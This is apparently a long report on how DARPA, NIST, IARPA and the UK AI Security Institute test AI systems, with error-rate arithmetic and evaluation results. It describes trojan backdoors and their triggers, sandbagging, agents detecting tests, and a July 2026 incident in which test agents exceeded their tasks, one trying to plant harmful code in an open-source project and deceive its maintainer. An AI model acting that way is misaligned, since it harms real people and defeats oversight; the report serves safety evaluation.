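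*Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025), the program manager's briefing for bidders, sets out a 24-month plan. DARPA merges the winning teams into one red team, so they don't compete after selection. The red team spends nine months on a self-driving ground vehicle and nine on a drone, combining physical, electronic and software techniques. It runs experiments at the end of months 1, 3, 6 and 9 of each exercise. DARPA also plans to vary how much the red team knows about each system, to find out how much that knowledge helps.

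The red team's effectiveness, R, is

R = 1 / (θ_P P + θ_T T + θ_C C).

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of producing the attack on a normalised scale, and the θs are weights that add up to one. After the first experiment sets a baseline, R should rise by 10%, 20% and finally 40%.

Suppose the three weights are equal and an attack slows the vehicle from 10 m/s to 7 m/s, so that P is 0.7. If T and C are also 0.7, R is 1/0.7, or about 1.43. If the team then learns to produce the same attack faster and more cheaply, so that T and C fall to 0.4, the average of the three terms drops to 0.5 and R rises to 2, exactly 40% higher. The team has met the final goal without slowing the vehicle any further. This may be reasonable, since a cheap attack is a greater threat than an expensive one, but a 40% gain in R would not mean that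 the team had found worse vulnerabilities.

The briefing lists the mission failure rate as the measurement under attack for the drone, which, taken literally, would make P rise and R fall whenever the red team did well. It also describes 1/R as a proxy for security risk, although 1/R is smallest when attacks are cheap, quick and damaging. DARPA may have since corrected both problems. Average speed is also a rough measure for the ground vehicle, because an attack that sent the vehicle quickly in the wrong direction might barely change it.

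SABER has no published results so far. DARPA awarded BAE Systems a contract worth about $3.9 million on 1 February 2026, according to SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026), so a full 24 months of work from that date would run into 2028. Some results may never become public because, under Bastian's plan, part of the program is classified. The program covers only AI that recognises and classifies things, not large language models. DARPA's work on mathematical guarantees for AI capabilities belongs to a different program, AI Quantified.

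### Do deadlines and demonstrations help?

TaxiNet is the best argument for the DARPA model. Aircraft companies rarely let university researchers test a prototype and publish that it fails 45% of the time. Assured Autonomy gave both sides a reason to do it. The deadline probably mattered too, because it forced teams to connect tools they might otherwise have kept developing separately. Fremont and colleagues describe their work as the first demonstration, on an industrial system, of a single set of tools for finding failures, explaining them and retraining the network.

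Demonstrations can also make progress look greater than it is. In January 2020 DARPA announced that the aircraft teams had shown they could "provably" improve safety, but it gave no failure rates. Four months later the Berkeley paper reported a failure rate of 14% for the best retrained network. Both can be true, because the monitors could make the aircraft safer without improving the network. But someone who read only the announcement would have had little idea how unreliable the network still was. Deliberately broken networks also make a demonstration clear, but they are presumably easier to catch than a good network that fails once in 10,000 runs.

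GARD made theory one of its three objectives and funded it separately, which weakens the charge that DARPA neglects theory. But the theory strand had no equivalent of the defence scores, and its teams had to connect some of their papers to the evaluation scenarios. Some valuable results, such as the work on clock synchronization that came out of NASA's unfinished SIFT proof, don't fit a schedule like that.

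The most serious weakness is upkeep. GARD passed from Hava Siegelmann, who launched it, to Draper, and Assured Autonomy passed from Sandeep Neema to William Martin, whom DOT&E's *Assured Autonomy* (2022) lists as its lead. There is no sign that either change of manager did much damage, and a new manager can bring new ideas. The end of funding is a bigger problem for a test bed like Armory than for most research software. Attackers keep inventing methods, so a library of attacks that nobody updates becomes a weaker test every year, and a defence that passes it gains a reputation it may not deserve. DARPA's call made the test-bed team responsible for maintaining the library, but only while the program lasted.

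A shared problem can continue indefinitely. The yearly competition for neural network verifiers adds new problems as the tools improve. Tests of defences need updating even more, because a better attack can defeat a defence, whereas a proof about a fixed network stays true.

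## How do NIST and other measurement institutes test AI?

NIST mainly tests AI by running developers' software on secret test data and publishing the error rates. This allows fair comparisons between programs, which are hard to make when each developer picks its own test and reports its own score. A measurement institute also defines the errors, estimates how much of a result could be due to chance, and has no product to promote.

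The approach is older than modern AI. NIST started testing fingerprint identification systems in the 1960s, according to *Balancing Knowledge and Governance*, the 2023 testimony to Congress by Tabassi, then head of NIST's work on trustworthy AI. Most of NIST's AI testing now happens in its Information Technology Laboratory, which is separate from the US center.

### Two ways to get a face wrong

A face recognition program compares two photographs and gives them a similarity score. Whoever runs the program chooses a threshold, and the program declares a match when the score reaches it. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) uses two error rates, both of which depend on the threshold. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between photographs of different people in which the program declares a match. The false non-match rate is the share of comparisons between photographs of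 the same person in which it does not.

Suppose the software at a border gate compares travellers with their passport photographs. At one threshold, it accepts 10 of 10,000 impostors, a false match rate of 0.1%, and rejects 5 of 1,000 genuine travellers, a false non-match rate of 0.5%. At a higher threshold, the same software accepts only one impostor but rejects 20 genuine travellers, so the rates are 0.01% and 2%. Its maker could truthfully advertise any of these four numbers. To compare programs fairly, NIST sets each one's threshold to give the same false match rate and then compares their false non-match rates.

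Searching a database is harder than checking one passport. With a false match rate of one in a million, a search through 12 million people would produce 12 false matches on average. NIST therefore tests searches separately. It measures how often a program misses a person who is in the database and how often it returns somebody when the right person isn't there. Police may set the threshold to zero, so the program always returns its best candidates for an investigator to judge.

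Developers send their face recognition programs to NIST, which runs them on photographs it holds. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2018) reports that the best software failed to find the right person in about 5% of database searches in 2010, 4% in 2014 and 0.2% in 2018. Most of the gain after 2014 came from developers switching to deep neural networks. NIST's tests showed buyers how large the improvement was and which companies had made it.

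Publishing results by name also gives companies a reason to keep submitting. Biometric Update's *Entrust face biometrics show major gains in NIST FRTE* reports that Entrust's software climbed from 289th to 178th in a category of the January 2026 results. ID Tech Wire's *IDEMIA reports top placements in latest NIST face recognition tests* (2026) relays IDEMIA's statement that it had cut its errors on visa photographs by more than 40% since its 2025 submission.

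### Who gets misidentified

An average error rate can hide large differences between groups. NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations* describes a December 2019 study that measured these differences in nearly 200 algorithms. In one-to-one comparisons, false match rates were often 10 to 100 times higher for Asian and African American faces than for white faces, depending on the algorithm. With a 100-fold difference, a threshold that wrongly accepts one white impostor in 10,000 would accept one in 100 from another group.

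Some algorithms from Asian developers showed no such gap between Asian and white faces. NIST suggested that more diverse training data might therefore reduce the problem, although it had not examined how the developers trained their software.

This is probably the best example of what a neutral tester can add. No company could have compared its rivals' software on this scale, and few would have wanted to publish the result. But NIST tests the algorithm, not how shops or police forces use it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States linked to face recognition errors by March 2026. In one case, police held a woman who was eight months pregnant for 11 hours over a carjacking, although surveillance footage showed that the suspect was not pregnant. A more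 accurate algorithm might have prevented the bad match, but checking the footage would also have prevented the arrest.

### Finding a hidden trigger

NIST used the same arrangement for a harder problem in TrojAI, a program of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies. A trojan is hidden behaviour that someone planted in a model. Majurski, Juba and colleagues give the example of a traffic-sign classifier whose training data include a few stop signs with yellow squares, labelled as speed limit signs. The trained model works normally except that it classifies a stop sign with a yellow square as a speed limit sign.

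IARPA wanted to protect buyers who receive a finished model and can't inspect its training data. According to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of IARPA's program (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), NIST and its partners trained 19,264 models, roughly half of them with trojans. In each round they released some of the models with the answers, and research teams used these to build detectors. The teams then sent their detectors to NIST, which ran them on hidden models on an offline server and posted the scores.

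NIST did not share the hidden models with the teams, even though doing so would have been much easier. IARPA wanted automatic detectors, and a researcher who had the models might have found a trojan by hand. In many rounds NIST also kept a second hidden set, because a team that submitted often enough could have used its scores to tune a detector to the first set.

The teams settled on two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters without running the model. It is fast but works less well on large models. Trigger inversion searches for an input pattern that makes the model misbehave. If a tiny patch makes the model classify every stop sign as a speed limit sign, someone may have planted that weakness.

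NIST scored the detectors by AUC, which is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen trojaned model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. These are the best results that Reese and colleagues list for trigger inversion:

| Type of model | Best AUC in each round |
|---|---|
| Image classifiers | 0.91 (June 2020), 0.91 (August 2020), 0.92 (December 2020), 0.93 (February 2021), 0.86 (September 2022) |
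| Sentiment classifiers | 0.95 (March 2021), 0.94 (April 2021) |
| Other language tasks | 0.92 (May 2021), 0.92 (September 2021), 0.92 (January 2022) |
| Object detectors | 0.96 (August 2022), 0.93 (February 2023) |
| Reinforcement-learning agents | 1.00 (July 2023), 1.00 (August 2023) |
| Android malware detectors | 0.99 (November 2023) |
| Network traffic classifiers | 0.71 (February 2024) |
| Large language models | 1.00 (April 2024) |

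The list covers 17 rounds and leaves out about ten others, so it may flatter the method.

The program first scored detectors by cross-entropy, which penalizes confident mistakes severely, but switched to AUC because teams were spending a lot of time adjusting their probabilities instead of finding trojans. In August 2020, one detector had a cross-entropy of 6.19, where lower is better, although answering "50%" for every model would have scored 0.69. Its AUC was 0.71, so it could tell the models apart better than chance but was far too confident in its answers.

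### Why good detectors failed on the next round

The teams kept rebuilding their detectors, so scores that look steady from round to round don't show that a detector built for one round worked on another. When NIST ran old detectors on models from other rounds, many of the detectors did badly. Detectors from a Purdue and Rutgers team did well on the August 2020 image classifiers they were built for, but poorly on those of February 2021. The team's later detectors did better on models from other rounds. Detectors from SRI, the institute that developed SIFT and PVS, did well on the February 2021 models but poorly on the two earlier sets.

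One reason is that detectors relied on assumptions about the trigger. Many looked for a small patch, so a trigger that changed the colour of the whole picture, like a photo filter, could defeat them. Reese and colleagues also found that detectors were very sensitive to training details, such as the learning rate.

Some detectors had also overfitted to the released models. In the February 2021 round, three early submissions from the Purdue and Rutgers team did very well on the released models and poorly on the hidden ones. Without the hidden models, these detectors would have looked excellent. The teams that NIST examined did about equally well on both hidden sets, which suggests that they had not extracted the answers through repeated submissions.

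The perfect score on language models needs even more caution because that round had only 12 hidden models. By the same calculation as for the drone's simulated encounters, 12 correct answers out of 12 support only an error rate below about 22%, at 95% confidence.

The trojans were also unusually easy to find. One trigger was the phrase "mercury laboratory thermometer", and a model trained on it would complete the phrase after seeing only "mercury". Every trigger in the official test worked more than 95% of the time. When researchers tried four detectors that had scored perfectly on 12 models with less reliable triggers, results varied widely, and the worst detector did little better than guessing. An attacker who can try a trigger many times might accept an unreliable one.

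Weak triggers don't always defeat detectors. In the same experiment on an earlier set of question-answering models, the typical detector's AUC fell by less than 0.05.

Detectors also had trouble with clean models. A classifier trained mostly on pictures of cows on grass may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow, and a detector can mistake this shortcut for a trojan. The difference may not matter much to a buyer, because an attacker could exploit either.

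In later rounds, teams had to remove trojans. Their score, called fidelity, was the fraction of the trojan's success rate that a repair eliminated times the fraction of the model's normal accuracy that it preserved. If a repair cuts the trojan's success rate from 90% to 9% and the model's accuracy from 80% to 72%, the fidelity is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Multiplying the fractions gives a low score to a repair that leaves the trojan intact or destroys the model's normal accuracy.

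On image classifiers, SRI's best method scored above 0.9, compared with 0.52 for deleting some of the model's weights. But a high score doesn't prove the model is clean, and Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem. They are even more pessimistic about today's largest language models, where a trigger could be an abstract idea instead of a phrase and there are too many possible inputs to search.

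### A vocabulary and a workbench

The yellow square in TrojAI and the altered images in DARPA's GARD program can produce the same wrong answer, but they need different defences. NIST's taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, published in 2024 and revised in 2025, classifies planting a trojan through the training data as a poisoning attack and altering an input to fool a finished model as an evasion attack. The taxonomy also covers attacks that extract private information and attacks that make a generative model produce content its developer tried to block. It sorts attacks by what the attacker wants, knows and can change.

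In an assurance case, a developer who claims that a model is "robust to attack" might have tested it only against evasion. If the claim has to name the type of attack and the attacker's knowledge, a reviewer can see what the developer did not test.

Dioptra is NIST's software for running such tests. Tabassi explains that users can swap datasets, models, attacks and defences independently. An engineer could keep the traffic-sign model and the attack the same, change only the defence, and measure how much accuracy the new defence preserves. NIST released a version as a free download in July 2024.

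Dioptra does much the same job as Armory, the test bed from GARD. Neither provides the independence of a sequestered test, because the developer can still choose the data, the attacks and which results to publish.

### A new test site for AI models

In July 2026 NIST launched the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), which extends sequestered testing to many more tasks. NIST (2026) invites organisations to supply private datasets and developers to supply models. A hospital, for example, could find out how well several models read its scans without publishing the scans or building its own test system. NIST eventually wants AITE to include hundreds of tests.

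NIST's AITE started with three tasks, all of which combine images and text. The *AITE Overview* lists 641 trials on controlling quantum dots (tiny semiconductor devices that trap electrons), 10,000 on checking variations in the human genome, and 3,000 on recognising public safety events.

In the quantum dot test, a model is given part of a measurement and outputs the probabilities that it shows no dot, one dot or two. NIST's *AITE Test Results* gives the first model a mean squared error of 0.27, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 0.30. Given this uncertainty, another model that scored 0.26 on the same trials would not clearly be better. The interval's width shrinks with the square root of the number of trials, so halving it would take about 2,600 trials.

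Without a baseline, though, it is hard to tell whether 0.27 is a good score. Suppose the experts label each image with a single correct answer. A model that ignored the image and always gave each of the three possibilities a one-third chance would score 0.22 if NIST averages the squared errors over the possibilities, and 0.67 if it adds them. Lower scores are better, so 0.27 is worse than this baseline in the first case and much better in the second. Publishing the baseline score alongside the others would show which case applies.

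NIST's *FAQs* warn against expecting similar performance on new data or tasks. TrojAI's experience suggests this warning is justified, and that adding many different tests will be more informative than repeating a few.

### A framework without a pass mark

NIST's best-known work on AI, the AI Risk Management Framework, is voluntary guidance rather than a test. NIST released it in January 2023, at the direction of Congress, for any organisation that builds or uses AI. Its four parts are govern, map, measure and manage. A drone operator who followed it would decide who is responsible for the drone's risks, work out whom it could harm, choose ways to measure those risks, and act on the results. The framework also describes what makes AI trustworthy, including safety, reliability, security, privacy and fairness.

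The framework provides no test data and sets no maximum error rate. One operator could accept a camera that misses 1% of approaching aircraft, another could accept one that misses 10%, and both could say they follow the framework. Critics argue that following a framework that has no measurable thresholds is weak evidence that a system is safe.

NIST says the right threshold depends on the use. Tabassi told Congress that accuracy alone can't determine whether an organisation should deploy a system, and that the tolerance for error falls as the possible harm rises. An error rate that is fine for sorting holiday photographs would be unacceptable for making arrests. NIST also has no power to impose a limit, because it is not a regulator.

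This is a good argument against one threshold for all AI, but it doesn't rule out thresholds for particular uses. NASA's one-in-a-billion target for flight computers was such a threshold, and it was useful because it showed engineers that testing could not be enough. NIST is instead helping organisations design their own tests. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes an August draft that sets out a four-stage method for this. The method could make the framework's "measure" step more concrete, but organisations would still choose their own pass marks.

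Measurement institutes elsewhere have gone a little further. Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST) publishes a guideline on machine learning quality that sets levels for properties such as safety, performance and fairness. Developers pick the level their application needs, and higher levels require more rigorous work. France's national metrology and testing laboratory, LNE, has offered a certificate since 2021 for the processes companies use to design, develop, evaluate and maintain AI. An auditor can refuse the certificate, and NIST's framework has no equivalent sanction. But the certificate covers the company's process, so a buyer who wants to know a particular model's error rate still has to test the model.

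## What have national AI safety institutes built and found?

The institutes have built software for testing AI models and used it to measure, among other things, how far an AI agent can get into a simulated company network. They have also run experiments on how much a chatbot can shift people's political opinions. In July 2026, the UK institute learned by accident that agents under test could act against real people.

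These tests are harder to design than NIST's. In a face recognition test, the testers already know which photographs show the same person. A general-purpose model can attempt almost any task, so the institutes have to decide which tasks matter, build them, and work out what a pass or fail means.

### One task in Inspect

UK AISI released Inspect, its open-source framework for evaluations, in 2024 and now develops it with an outside group, Meridian Labs. Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model can hack. A common exercise is capture the flag, in which somebody hides a short piece of text, the flag, on a computer and the player has to find it. The documentation, UK AISI's *Inspect*, shows how to put such a test together:

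1. The dataset lists the challenges. Each has an input, which is the instruction to the model, and a target, which is the flag.
2. The solver is the procedure that produces an answer. Here it is a loop in which the model reasons about what to do, uses a tool, reads the result and starts again, until it submits an answer.
3. The tools let the model run commands and short Python programs.
4. The sandbox is an isolated environment in which those commands run, so that the model can't reach the tester's other systems.
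5. The scorer marks a pass if the flag appears in the submitted answer.
6. The log keeps the scores and a transcript of what the model did.

In one challenge, the agent might list the folders on the machine, open a promising file, find some text in the right format and submit it.

The tester's settings affect the score. The documentation's example allows three attempts at each challenge. An agent with a 30% chance of success on each attempt would pass 66% of the time if the attempts were independent, so a score is hard to interpret without the number of attempts.

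Testers also need to read the logs, because the scorer can't distinguish an agent that broke into the machine from one that got the flag in an unintended way. In July 2026, UK AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. It has released two tools, Inspect Scout and Transect, for analysing long transcripts.

Inspect can use a model to grade free-text answers. By default, the grader is the model being tested, so testers who want independent evidence should choose a different one.

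Inspect can also report the standard error of a score, which measures how much the score would vary by chance. If a model passes 60 of 100 tasks, the standard error is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 100) ≈ 0.049,

or about 5 percentage points. Doubling this gives a 95% range of roughly plus or minus 10 points, so the model's true pass rate on tasks of this kind could be anywhere from 50% to 70%. Narrowing the range to plus or minus 5 points would take 400 tasks.

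Suppose a second model passes 70 of the same tasks. The tester can then compare the two models task by task. If the second model solved 14 tasks that the first failed, and failed 4 that the first solved, the uncertainty on the 10-point difference is about 8 points, so the second model is probably better. If the two scores were independent, the uncertainty would be about 13 points, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

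All of this covers only chance. If the tasks are a poor sample of what hackers do, adding more of them won't help.

### How well can a model change someone's mind?

Some risks depend on how people respond to a model, so testing for them requires human participants. UK AISI's largest published example is a study of political persuasion with Oxford, the London School of Economics, Stanford and MIT. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK, covering 19 models and 707 political issues.

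Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale, talked to a model, and then rated it again. In the treatment group, the model had instructions to argue for a particular position. A control group had no persuasive conversation. If the treatment group averaged 60 afterward and the control group averaged 50, the persuasive effect would be 10 percentage points.

The researchers varied the models and their instructions to find out what made a model persuasive:

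| Change | Gain in persuasive effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.59 |
| A March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of an August 2024 version | 3.50 |
| Picking each reply with a model trained to predict persuasion (open-weight models) | 2.32 |
| Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Giving the model information about the person | 0.43 |

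The two versions of GPT-4o were probably the same size, so the difference between them came from the later stages of training. That difference was larger than the predicted gain from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

The researchers had a model write at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. A second model, trained on 56,283 earlier conversations, then chose the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This raised the effect of a small open-weight model from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. Someone who wanted a persuasive model would therefore not need one of the largest.

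None of the three ways the researchers tried of using personal information to tailor arguments to each person added more than a point, which is reassuring because many people worry that AI will manipulate voters this way.

Models were most persuasive when they made many checkable claims in a conversation, but those claims also tended to be less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was instructed to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of the factors they tested would move opinion by 15.9 points and produce about 22 checkable claims per conversation, between six and seven of them inaccurate.

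The inaccuracy may be a side effect of making so many claims rather than the reason people changed their minds. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it became less accurate but not significantly more persuasive.

The control group makes this unusually strong evidence of how AI affects people. A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. The main weakness is that participants were paid. They stayed for an average of seven turns when only two were required, but Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that people may not choose to have long political arguments with a chatbot in ordinary life.

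They also suggested that AI might out-argue even the best human persuaders, because it can produce relevant information almost instantly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) tested this. Its first experiment compared AI with random members of the public, the winners of a persuasion tournament, and elite debaters, including four world champions. AI was more persuasive than the experts.

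### Hacking tests before and after release

UK AISI tests hacking ability with short tasks and cyber ranges. Each short task covers a specific skill, and the difficulty ranges from what a data analyst could manage to what usually takes an expert. Cyber ranges are simulated networks where an agent has to carry out a whole attack. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes a range called The Last Ones, a company network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

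The ranges have no defenders, and there is no penalty for setting off alarms. An agent that completes a range has shown that it can plan and carry out a long attack, but not that it could do the same to a well-defended company.

Developers give UK AISI access to some models before release. In late 2024, it worked with the US center to evaluate Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before deployment. Its test of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 attracted the most attention. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive the model for safety testing, and security experts widely cited its findings, published six days after Anthropic announced the model.

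UK AISI found that Mythos Preview continued the existing trend on capture-the-flag challenges but was significantly better than earlier models at multi-step attacks. Running both kinds of test is useful because the short capture-the-flag tasks alone would have made the model look like a routine improvement. Later that month, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of the simulated attacks from start to finish.

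Defenders then need to know how soon anyone will be able to download a model this capable. Developers of closed models can monitor users, block dangerous requests and withdraw access. A developer loses these controls once it releases a model's weights, and other people can often remove the safeguards trained into the model.

In July 2026 UK AISI published its first public estimate of the gap. It gave two open-weight models 70 of the short tasks, with five attempts at each, and ran them ten times on The Last Ones. For each result it looked for a closed model that had done about as well and counted the months between the two releases.

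| Open-weight model | Short tasks | The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Level with Claude Opus 4.6, released 4 months earlier | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, released just under 7 months earlier |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier |

UK AISI concludes that the two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro, trail the best closed models by four to seven months, compared with six to ten for most of 2025. That estimate is fair for GLM-5.2. But V4-Pro must be more than seven months behind on long attacks, because it did worse on The Last Ones than a seven-month-old closed model that was not among the best at hacking.

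The estimate is also imprecise. With 70 tasks, a score near 60% has a 95% range of about plus or minus 12 points if the tasks are a random sample, and only eight tasks are at expert level. The difference between a four-month gap and a five-month gap is probably not meaningful. The change since 2025 is more convincing, although the gap could widen again if open-weight developers can't match the improvement in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

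A full-length run on a range cost about $85 with either version of Claude Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, so $85 would buy about 70 runs with V4-Pro. Repeated runs would help an attacker whose model sometimes got through, but not one whose model always stalled at the same step.

### The US center

The US center depends on developers' cooperation for much of its work. Developers control access to their closed models, so the center can test one before release, or with its safety filters off, only if the developer agrees. In August 2026 the White House finalised a wider voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced American models, weeks after AI agents breached companies' systems (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*).

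Institutes need no agreement to test models that anyone can download. NIST lists an evaluation of several leading models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, among the center's work. In July 2026 the center and UK AISI jointly assessed another Chinese model, Kimi K3, and found that it trailed the leading American closed models at hacking. When two institutes run tests together, each can question the other's choice of tasks and settings. This matters more when the model comes from a rival country and people may suspect the testers of bias.

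The center has also built a test with Scale AI, a company that develops evaluations for governments and businesses. The two signed a cooperative research and development agreement in February 2025. The first result was DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the government chose the subject, experts wrote the questions, and evaluators with PhD-level knowledge reviewed them.

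Scale tested roughly 30 models on DualChem. A typical model answered about 50% of the questions correctly, and the best answered about 67%. With 600 questions, each score has a 95% confidence interval of about 4 points either way, so the gap between the typical and best models is much too large to be due to chance.

A model that scores higher on this test knows more chemistry, so it could also help more with something harmful. The researchers therefore looked at when models chose to answer. They expected models to refuse when the risk was high and the benefit low, and to answer when the reverse was true, but they found no such pattern. Models answered most of the questions they had themselves flagged as potentially dual-use.

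Developers could use that finding to train models to weigh risk against benefit. It doesn't show how much a model would help a novice, which Scale calls uplift. Measuring uplift requires comparing novices who have the model with a group who don't, like the control group in the persuasion study.

Scale and the center withheld the questions from developers for the same reason that NIST withheld the hidden models in TrojAI. Scale's head of policy told FedScoop that governments need their own tests because models overfit to those that are widely distributed.

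### Testing across borders

A model goes on sale in many countries at once, but one institute's results may not hold in another language or with another tester's settings. In 2024 several governments set up a network of institutes to work on this problem together. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. The network has since dropped "safety" from its name and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

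The network's joint tests are mainly experiments on testing methods. In July 2025 UK AISI published an exercise on testing agents, which covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats. In July 2026 members met in Seoul, and the network completed its first guidance on best practice.

Some members also work in pairs. UK AISI partnered with Inria, France's national research institute for digital science, in February 2024, and agreed to share research findings with its Australian counterpart in May 2026. Older public bodies in the member countries have also contributed methods, such as the quality levels from AIST in Japan and the PyRAT verifier from the CEA in France.

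### When agents under test acted against real people

In late July 2026, UK AISI carried out 122 runs with seven models to compare a new cyber range with an existing one. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how, in ten of those runs, agents went beyond the task and took action against real people and organisations on the internet. The institute counted 19 such actions between 25 and 28 July.

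In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public open-source project and to deceive the person responsible for approving it, who refused. UK AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm, but it concedes that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided because people were alert.

UK AISI had given the agents open internet access to let them download tools, so they had not broken out of the sandbox. It had also turned off the developers' filters against misuse to measure the models' full ability. Both choices were common practice in such tests. Nobody had given the agents any instructions about deceiving people.

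UK AISI also made mistakes. In some runs, errors in the instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond the intended task. These errors don't fully explain the misbehavior, because agents sometimes misbehaved even when they had everything they needed. The institute had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier, weaker models, and it admits it didn't reconsider soon enough.

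Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. The 21% should not be read as Mythos 5's rate of misbehaviour. Most of the actions were part of one agent's sustained effort, and that agent left instructions and accounts online that later agents found and used. The runs were therefore not independent, so the formula for the standard error doesn't apply.

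UK AISI also can't say how far the agents understood that they were dealing with real people and not part of the exercise. This matters because the agents may have made a dangerous mistake in thinking everyone was fictional, or they may have been willing to deceive people they knew were real to finish a task.

On the morning of 28 July, the institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine, and it stopped every run within an hour of the alert. But the first actions had taken place three days earlier. The alert came from general security monitoring because the evaluation had no monitoring of its own.

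UK AISI published its account on 4 August and said it planned to have METR, an independent evaluator, review the incident. On the same day, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two outside testers had reported incidents involving its models. In Inside AI Policy's *Harvard's Schneier Praises UK AISI's Evaluation of Frontier AI's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Bruce Schneier, a security expert at Harvard, called the institute a good group that was trying to think these things through. He compared the agents to genies that grant a wish in an unexpected way.

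UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (1 October 2026) announced that the institute could resume most testing after making three changes with help from the National Cyber Security Centre. The institute tightened its controls on internet access, began monitoring evaluations while they run, and reassessed how it designs them. Testers now have to justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default.

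These changes are a kind of runtime assurance for the test itself. They also make the tests less realistic, because a real attacker's agent would have full internet access. UK AISI hopes that fine-grained controls will preserve most of the realism, but a model that fails with restricted access might have succeeded with full access.

UK AISI also responded to the incident by building simulations of the same kind of attack on open-source software, which were ready by 28 September. The simulations put no real people at risk and let testers compare models under controlled conditions. UK AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted such attacks more often than the company's earlier models.

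### Can a test show that a model is not dangerous?

The most common objection to evaluations is that when a model fails a test, this is only weak evidence that it lacks the capability. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes a passed test as a lower bound on what the model can do.

An attack that fails in every test may still work. As with the drone's simulated encounters, 100 independent failures in 100 attempts are still consistent with a true success rate of about 3%. At that rate, someone who made another 100 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. To be confident that an attacker would fail, the tester would have to make many more attempts than any plausible attacker. That could be expensive for an open-weight model that is cheap to run, because attackers can make many attempts too.

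The institutes accept the objection in principle and try to make failed tests more informative. One way is elicitation, which means working to get a model's best performance before recording a score. Testers can read the transcripts of failed attempts to find out what went wrong. Repeated formatting errors, which a small change might fix, are weaker evidence that the agent lacks an ability than a failure to understand the problem. UK AISI published a protocol for elicitation experiments in July 2025.

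In 2026 UK AISI showed that raising the limit on how much computing power an agent can use changes its measured capability and how fast the best models appear to improve. A test with a low limit can therefore make a dangerous model look safe.

Comparisons between models are less sensitive to this problem. For the main results of the open-weight study, UK AISI limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes). When it raised the limit to 50 million and used its full set of 96 tasks, each open-weight model still matched the same closed models, because the performance of both had improved or stayed the same together. But UK AISI made no special effort to improve the open-weight models' performance, so it thinks it slightly underestimated them.

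A harder problem is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs worse than it can, so more attempts and more computing power don't help. UK AISI evaluated ten methods for detecting sandbagging in an auditing game, in which one team prepares models that hide their abilities and another tries to identify them.

A model might also behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested. In April 2026, UK AISI put an open-source agent in a sandbox on the institute's research platform and tried to hide where it was. The agent still identified the institute by name and one of its human operators.

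In November 2024, UK AISI published its most direct reply to the objection, a template for the part of a safety case that argues a model lacks offensive cyber capabilities. Anyone using the template has to identify what an attacker would need the model to do, find tasks that are no harder, and show that the model fails them despite serious efforts to help it succeed. Reviewers can then challenge each step, for example by proposing an easier task or a better tool.

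This is a reasonable answer for a weak model. An agent that can't complete beginners' exercises is unlikely to break into a well-defended network, whatever tools it has. But the argument gets weaker as models improve, and GPT-5.5 has already completed a simulated attack from start to finish. For a model like that, a developer would have to argue that its safeguards work or that real defences would stop it, and a model's failures on capability tests can't establish either.

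## Can public research extend mathematical guarantees to today's large models?

Public research has not yet produced a mathematical guarantee for a large general-purpose model. The UK's main research program on the problem aims to have such a model produce plans, controllers or code that a much simpler program can check. It doesn't try to prove anything about the model directly.

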